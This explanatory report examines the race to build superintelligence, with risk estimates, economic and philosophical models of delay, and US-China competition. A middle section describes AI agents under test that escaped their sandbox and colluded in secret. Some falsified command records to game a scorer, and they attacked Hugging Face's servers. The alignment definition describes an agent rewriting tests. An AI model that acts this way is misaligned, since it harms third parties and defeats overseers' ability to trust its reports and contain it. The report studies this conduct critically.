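# Is the race to build superintelligence justified, and who should decide how fast frontier AI is deployed?

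## What is the race, and why is its pace in dispute?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, and each tries to outdo the others' latest models. Some of the people running these companies say the technology is dangerous and moving too fast. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that this was needed because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

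Writers agree on little beyond this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development but against stopping it, partly because a stop might let authoritarian states build the technology first. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races in order to set a good example pushes its rivals to race too. Tech Trenches, in the sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that it had slowed down.

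### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and people who follow the field closely disagree about how near it is. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes people, had already arrived. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed, arguing that AI systems do not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The term also has a looser official meaning in the United States, where federal agencies now have instructions to use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

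A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was one in November 2026. Which models qualify changes as the field advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, when the signatories of a well-known open letter wanted a six-month halt on training anything stronger, but it stopped being one long ago.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent instead rewrites the tests. The agent has shown skill and the program passes, but the agent has not done what the programmer wanted.

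Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. In the simplest case, a model designs and trains a better model, which then does the same job faster. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that this could happen within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A partial version already exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

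### Four decisions behind "how fast"

People who argue about the speed of AI are often arguing about different decisions. A company decides whether to train a model, whether to use it internally, whether to release it to anyone outside the company, and whether to release it to the public. It can hurry one of these steps and delay another.

In the argument over pausing, "how fast" refers to training. A pause temporarily stops the training or testing of more capable models. Pacing, the word Amodei prefers, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Two companies may also mean different stages of training. In August 2026 OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage, by at least six weeks. Neither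 step took a product off the market. As Tech Trenches pointed out, Anthropic released one major model ten days after Amodei's first public call for pacing and two more on November 9, three weeks before the delay was announced.

Worries about recursive self-improvement center on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models. A finished model can start writing code and running experiments for its successor before anyone outside the company has heard of it, so a rule that covers only products would not cover this work. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable limits internal use but does not set when customers get the model.

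Disputes over whether a company should withhold a finished model are about the speed of release, and a company can choose to release a model only partially. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI gave only security customers it had approved access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A company can also use staged release, widening access in steps and watching for harm at each one.

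The dispute over public release is separate, and concerns whether the public should adapt to AI step by step. Supporters of iterative deployment want companies to release a series of modestly stronger models so that society can learn from each. They can favor both slower training and faster public release, since both narrow the gap between what the companies have and what the public has seen.

### The competitors

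Three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok) follow. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The lead in the race is short-lived. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On October 27 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, and within about two weeks Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65. By November 18 Google had released four models in seven weeks, and the newest ranked third with 61, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

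How far China trails depends a good deal on the measure. In the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version of the index, before Artificial Analysis introduced new tests and kept more of the questions private, the leader was only 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download or soon will be able to. Blind votes by users suggest a smaller gap. In the week of November 16 to 22, the ranking site Arena gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, in 22nd place, 1,488, according to the technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that users would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. But a vote on which answer reads better is probably a weak test of which model can do hard research. Amodei estimates,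 according to WSOC-TV, that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the rankings at least fit his claim about the American companies.

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record. That was more than a year's revenue at the company's August pace, which Kahn (2026) put at $65 billion a year in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. A company with that much money behind it has promises to keep to its shareholders as well as to everyone else, and its shareholders lose money if a delay makes it lose the lead.

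### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Much of the argument about pace since then stems from this event.

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exam. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Each was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI ran the exam with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some had no solution.

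Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and found a way onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attackers ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

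Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the exam and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to find clues about the scorer so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers, as outsiders had first assumed. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. Its version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the operation could not have raised any scores.

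Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined it anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorized code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified the record of a command they ran. These were small and fairly obvious trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and, as far as METR could tell, not human readers. But the same trick would have altered records that human investigators rely on.

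Hugging Face and OpenAI detected the activity separately. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, then turned to a downloadable Chinese one because the providers' safety filters blocked the material. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on July 21. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not see what it meant.

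OpenAI blamed both the agents' training and their supervision. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted one another's goals too readily. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests, and estimated that the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that developers may need to pace the development of capabilities so that safeguards stay ahead.

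METR's account is the better evidence on what the agents did, but it has limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee. They agreed on the questions with OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They read a huge volume of material, largely with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so only OpenAI has given an assurance that the repairs will work.

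People can reasonably disagree about how alarming the incident was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a trend in the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition, and its forecast depends on that trend continuing. Jackson, the analyst who rejected talk of a singularity, stressed that the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could shut them down. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The attack also poses a harder problem for rule-makers, because no restriction on release would have prevented it. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

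### Main events, July to December 2026

- July: Employees of frontier AI companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" statement.
- July 8–13: Agents under test at OpenAI organized in secret and attacked Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.
- August 18: Kahn reported a two-week training pause at OpenAI.
- August 26: OpenAI and METR published their findings on the incident.
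- September 12: Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026); Altman and Musk backed him, The Indian Express reported.
- September 29: President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- October 26: Anthropic filed to go public and told investors that it had delayed a training run.
- October 28: Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).
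- November 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.
- November 19: Anthropic's shares began trading.
- November 30: Amodei proposed legislation on pace and announced that Anthropic's next pretraining run would wait until at least January, leaving it on hold through December.

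## Do the expected benefits justify the risk?

Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but he still wants it to advance, largely because of its potential in medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is even roughly right about the cures, a delay would also harm people, though nobody can identify them in advance.

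The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has argued most forcefully that stopping its development is also risky, because people will die whom it might have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, most of them within a few decades. A superintelligence might find out how to reverse ageing, and it might also help people avoid wars and counter engineered pandemics.

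### The case from catastrophe

The opposing case is that a failure could kill everyone, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The usual argument for such predictions is that developers train AI systems to achieve many different goals, and power is useful for almost all of them. A capable enough system may therefore learn to seek power in general, including over the people who could switch it off.

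Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), rejects the claim that this must happen. He thinks the claim relies on treating a loose argument about incentives as a proof, and he points out that real models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text instead of a single fixed goal. But he accepts a weaker version, that developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave, that some of the strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it will do more damage as the models become more capable. He also worries about terrorists using AI, a government or company using it to seize power, and mass unemployment. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

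Amodei cited his years of experience with messy AI systems as a reason to distrust theoretical predictions of doom. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that if this experience shows the predictions will fail in humanity's favour, Amodei ought to explain how. That request seems fair. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for Amodei's weaker version, since the agents were persistent and did things nobody had asked for, but it is much poorer evidence about the chance of extinction.

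### How large is the risk?

Nobody can measure this chance, so the available numbers are all opinions. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in 2023, among more than 2,700 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance of something like human extinction, or 10% on one of the four wordings of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The researchers disagreed a lot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that between 38% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. That paper uses 15% as its working figure for a catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control. The 15% is a judgment based on several surveys, not a direct result of any of them.

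Other groups give very different estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, conducted before a summit on existential risk, the median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100.

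Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions, since people could survive disempowerment. Part of it probably comes from who answered, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on reducing it, and so to attend such a summit. Superforecasters have no such stake, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The two older sets of answers predate the agents that caused this year's incidents.

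Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts survey and relayed the wider complaint that attention to speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts defends its method by noting that all four wordings of the question got similar results. This is decent evidence that researchers hold the views they reported, but it does not show that they are good forecasters. Informed people also disagree about the risk, with some putting it at 1% and others at 20%.

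### When a delay pays

A decision about delay depends on how much of the risk the delay would remove, not directly on the total risk.

Suppose a year's delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by Δp. With N people alive, the delay saves Δp × N lives on average. Its cost is D, the number of people who die because the cures arrive a year later. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile when

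Δp × N > D, or equivalently Δp > D/N.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI could have prevented all these deaths, a one-year delay would lose about 0.75% of the population. The delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a cut from 10% to 9.5% would not. The delay harms people who die in the last year before the delayed cures reach them, so slow clinical trials would postpone this loss but not remove it.

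How hard this test is to pass depends on the starting risk. The table shows what share of the risk a year of extra work would have to remove to pass, assuming each estimate is correct.

| Estimate of the risk | Who made it | Share a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | More than all of it |
| 3% | AI experts in the same tournament | 25% |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | 15% |
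| 10% | AI researchers, on one wording | 7.5% |
| 25% (includes disempowerment) | AI safety leaders, 2026 | 3% |

On these assumptions, someone who shares the superforecasters' view should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe, while someone who shares the safety leaders' view should accept it even for modest progress on safety.

Long delays are harder to justify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, and discusses how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. At 0.75% a year, removing the whole of a 10% risk justifies a wait of at most about 13 years. A longer halt needs a higher risk, a smaller benefit from AI or some value placed on people not yet born. The paper does say that the risk may be much higher, and it acknowledges that the halt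 would mean giving up useful AI.

The assumption that AI would save everyone strongly favours the case for speed. If it would save a third of those who die, the threshold falls to 0.25 points. The threshold also falls if existing or specialised models can deliver many of the cures, because delaying frontier AI would then delay only the remaining ones. The people saved may also not live much longer. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average victim, the threshold counted in years of life would be below 0.2 points. By that measure, the death of an 80-year-old is as great a loss as the death of a child only if AI can make old people young again.

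Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. If losing everyone who might live later counts as much as losing nine more populations like today's, the threshold drops tenfold, to 0.075 points. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if future people count, slow technological progress does enormous harm, because a mature civilisation could support vast numbers of people and every delay means some of them never live. But extinction would mean that none of them live, so even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction, as Bostrom now summarises the result.

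Waiting is also risky for someone who reasons this way, because another disaster could end civilisation in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other disasters had a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay would need to cut the AI risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be justified.

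All of this assumes that the extra time makes development safer. If a year of research removes almost none of the danger, the delay fails the test however large the danger is, although a large enough danger may be a reason never to launch. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't estimate the size of the reduction, which is the most important number for the calculation. A pause also leaves existing systems running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs this against the benefit of delay: an extra month of research makes later development safer but exposes people to the current systems for another month, so the delay is worthwhile only if the first effect is larger.

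### Growth against extinction: Jones's model

Counting lives leaves out prosperity, the other half of Amodei's hopes. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, includes it. In the first of its two models, AI raises growth in consumption per person from the usual 2% a year to 10%, but brings a constant yearly chance of ending humanity. Society decides how many years to run the AI.

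The decision turns on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States the usual figures are about $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Write g for growth from AI, δ for the yearly chance of extinction and v for this ratio. One more year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so society should continue until

v = g/δ.

With g at 10% and δ at 2%, the expected loss at the start is 12% of a year's consumption, already more than the 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on. With δ at 1%, the loss is 6%, so society should begin. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

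How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Then v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration, so the contrast between these results is more informative than either result alone.

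In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and takes the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
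| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible, greater wealth justifies little risk. Even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% or 2.6% risk, respectively, because the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. That ceiling does not apply to longer life, which offsets the danger directly because both change people's chances of dying. The economic case for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on medical benefits. A person who accepts the AI researchers' 5% risk estimate and has a γ of 2 should narrowly refuse AI that only makes people rich, but should readily accept AI that doubles their lifespan.

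It also follows that people should disagree about how much risk to accept. The poor should be willing to take bigger risks than the rich because they gain more from extra consumption and have less to lose.

With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, as one would expect. Surprisingly, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever. A society that could wait 20 years for a safer system would keep nearly all of those later benefits, so the result is a poor argument for hurrying.

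Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses. He later found that his code had missed better solutions because of an error, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in some further cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom treats waiting as the main question. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and so leaves out the future generations who were central to his 2003 argument.

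He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

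The 97% figure got a lot of attention, but it answers a question nobody faces, since launching later is also possible. Bostrom next assumes that safety research shrinks the risk by a steady fraction each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. The best launch date comes when one more year would lose as much through ordinary deaths as it gained in safety:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

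Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it shrinks, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. For example, if the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by 10% a year, with m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the expression is about 1.07 and the best wait is about eight months.

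Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in steps. The table shows the best length of wait when safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
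| Life after AI is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the last | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

One of his simplifications biases these results towards haste. He assumes a constant death rate with an average of 40 years of life left, which means that 2.5% of people die each year, over three times the real share of about 0.75%. Most people are young enough that they would survive a short delay. Putting 0.75% into the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the size of the difference shows that the exact waits are not very reliable.

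Bostrom's advice on when to pause may hold up better. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can study it directly, perhaps with its own help. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on developers being able to contain and test such a system safely, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at the time.

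Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have mostly attacked its starting assumptions. In comments on the forum version, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that the assumptions determine the conclusion, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. Another commenter pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

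Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as his complete ethics, but that it helps to work out what one part of a complicated morality implies. He added that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for distant generations. Another participant suggested that the public agrees, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. His argument is stronger, because even limited concern for future people changes the calculation. Valuing the entire human future only as much as the people now alive halves the risk reduction needed to justify a delay.

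Both economists' and philosophers' models also add up deaths in an odd way. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify more caution.

### Who takes the gamble

Even a correct calculation of the benefits and risks would not show that a company has the right to act on it. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient weighs the odds and then accepts or refuses the operation. Kulveit objected that in the model a planner schedules the surgery without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does decide, and that his analysis is meant to inform the choice, whoever ought to make it.

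Häggström is shocked that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He concedes that asking every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Whether or not that is the right standard, AI companies are badly placed to decide for everyone else. Bostrom observes that the people who launch it successfully might receive an outsized share of the profit and glory, and Binder found that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Even a surgeon with excellent odds needs the patient's permission, and an AI company would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have never been its customers.

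## Does the fear that someone worse will win justify racing?

Critics accuse AI companies of gambling with other people's lives. The usual reply is that somebody will build superintelligence, so it had better be somebody careful. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, and the rivals he has in mind are authoritarian states. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei in effect commits himself to racing by saying that others will go ahead regardless.

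The argument depends on four claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not this developer takes part.
2. If this developer stayed out, a worse one would lead.
3. A developer that leads can turn its lead into safety.
4. Taking part does not speed up the others so much that the gain disappears.

Companies and governments both use this argument, but their positions differ, so a claim that holds for one may not hold for the other.

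### Who would lead instead?

A single company can fairly say that others will carry on without it. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese developers would still be competing. The US and Chinese governments can't say this, because between them they control nearly all the leading developers. When they treat superintelligence as inevitable, they are assuming that they won't use that control to stop it.

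Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, names the Chinese Communist Party as the worse winner. Authoritarian rule has always needed people to watch and punish others, which limits its reach, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The Party already uses facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military is buying AI to coordinate swarms of drones. Anthropic also points to Claude Mythos Preview, its model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

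Anthropic says Chinese developers also have a weaker record on safety. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

This is a strong case against letting the Chinese state lead, but Anthropic would be replaced by OpenAI or Google, the developers directly behind it, not China. To justify its lead, Anthropic would have to show that both would handle it worse. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, but Amodei concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

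Some critics also doubt that a lead in AI would bring the power that Amodei fears. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This second question is a serious problem for anyone who wants to win a race to superintelligence. It weakens Anthropic's worry about repression less, because a government could automate surveillance with much weaker AI.

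### How far behind is China?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. On its index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Other estimates from 2026 differ, even on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it holding steady (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%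 in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*).

The estimates differ partly because they use different units. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so 2.7% and seven months could both be right. The ranking also changes quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The newest estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that the US lead could grow to nine months.

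The main reason for the gap is a shortage of chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that the United States can control. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

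Chinese companies have found ways around US chip export controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips they rent in Southeast Asian data centres. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals on November 16. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips.

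China is therefore unlikely to take the lead soon if American companies keep their present pace. People disagree about what would happen if those companies slowed down, and about whether they can use their lead to make AI safer.

### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

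A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still finishing first. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower stays behind as long as

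s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.1, but it would then have only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. That is worth no more to it than a 20% chance of the leader winning without disaster, which it values half as much as its own safe win. If enmity is 0.1, the same lead allows a safety of 1 and there is no disaster.

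Because the paper gives every team the same enmity, it is easy to miss that the e in this derivation is the follower's and that the leader's own enmity drops out. A conscientious leader is no safer than a ruthless one with the same lead, because how badly the follower wants to avoid losing limits both. In this model, the winner's character makes no difference to how safe the AI is, although people who race to keep a worse actor from winning usually assume that it does.

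The model also covers races in which teams know only their own capability, and races in which they don't know even their own. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
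| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When everyone's capability is known, extra teams add danger because they tend to shrink the gap between the best team and the second best.

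The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to cut corners. In the table, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but the reverse is true when capability matters much more than risk-taking.

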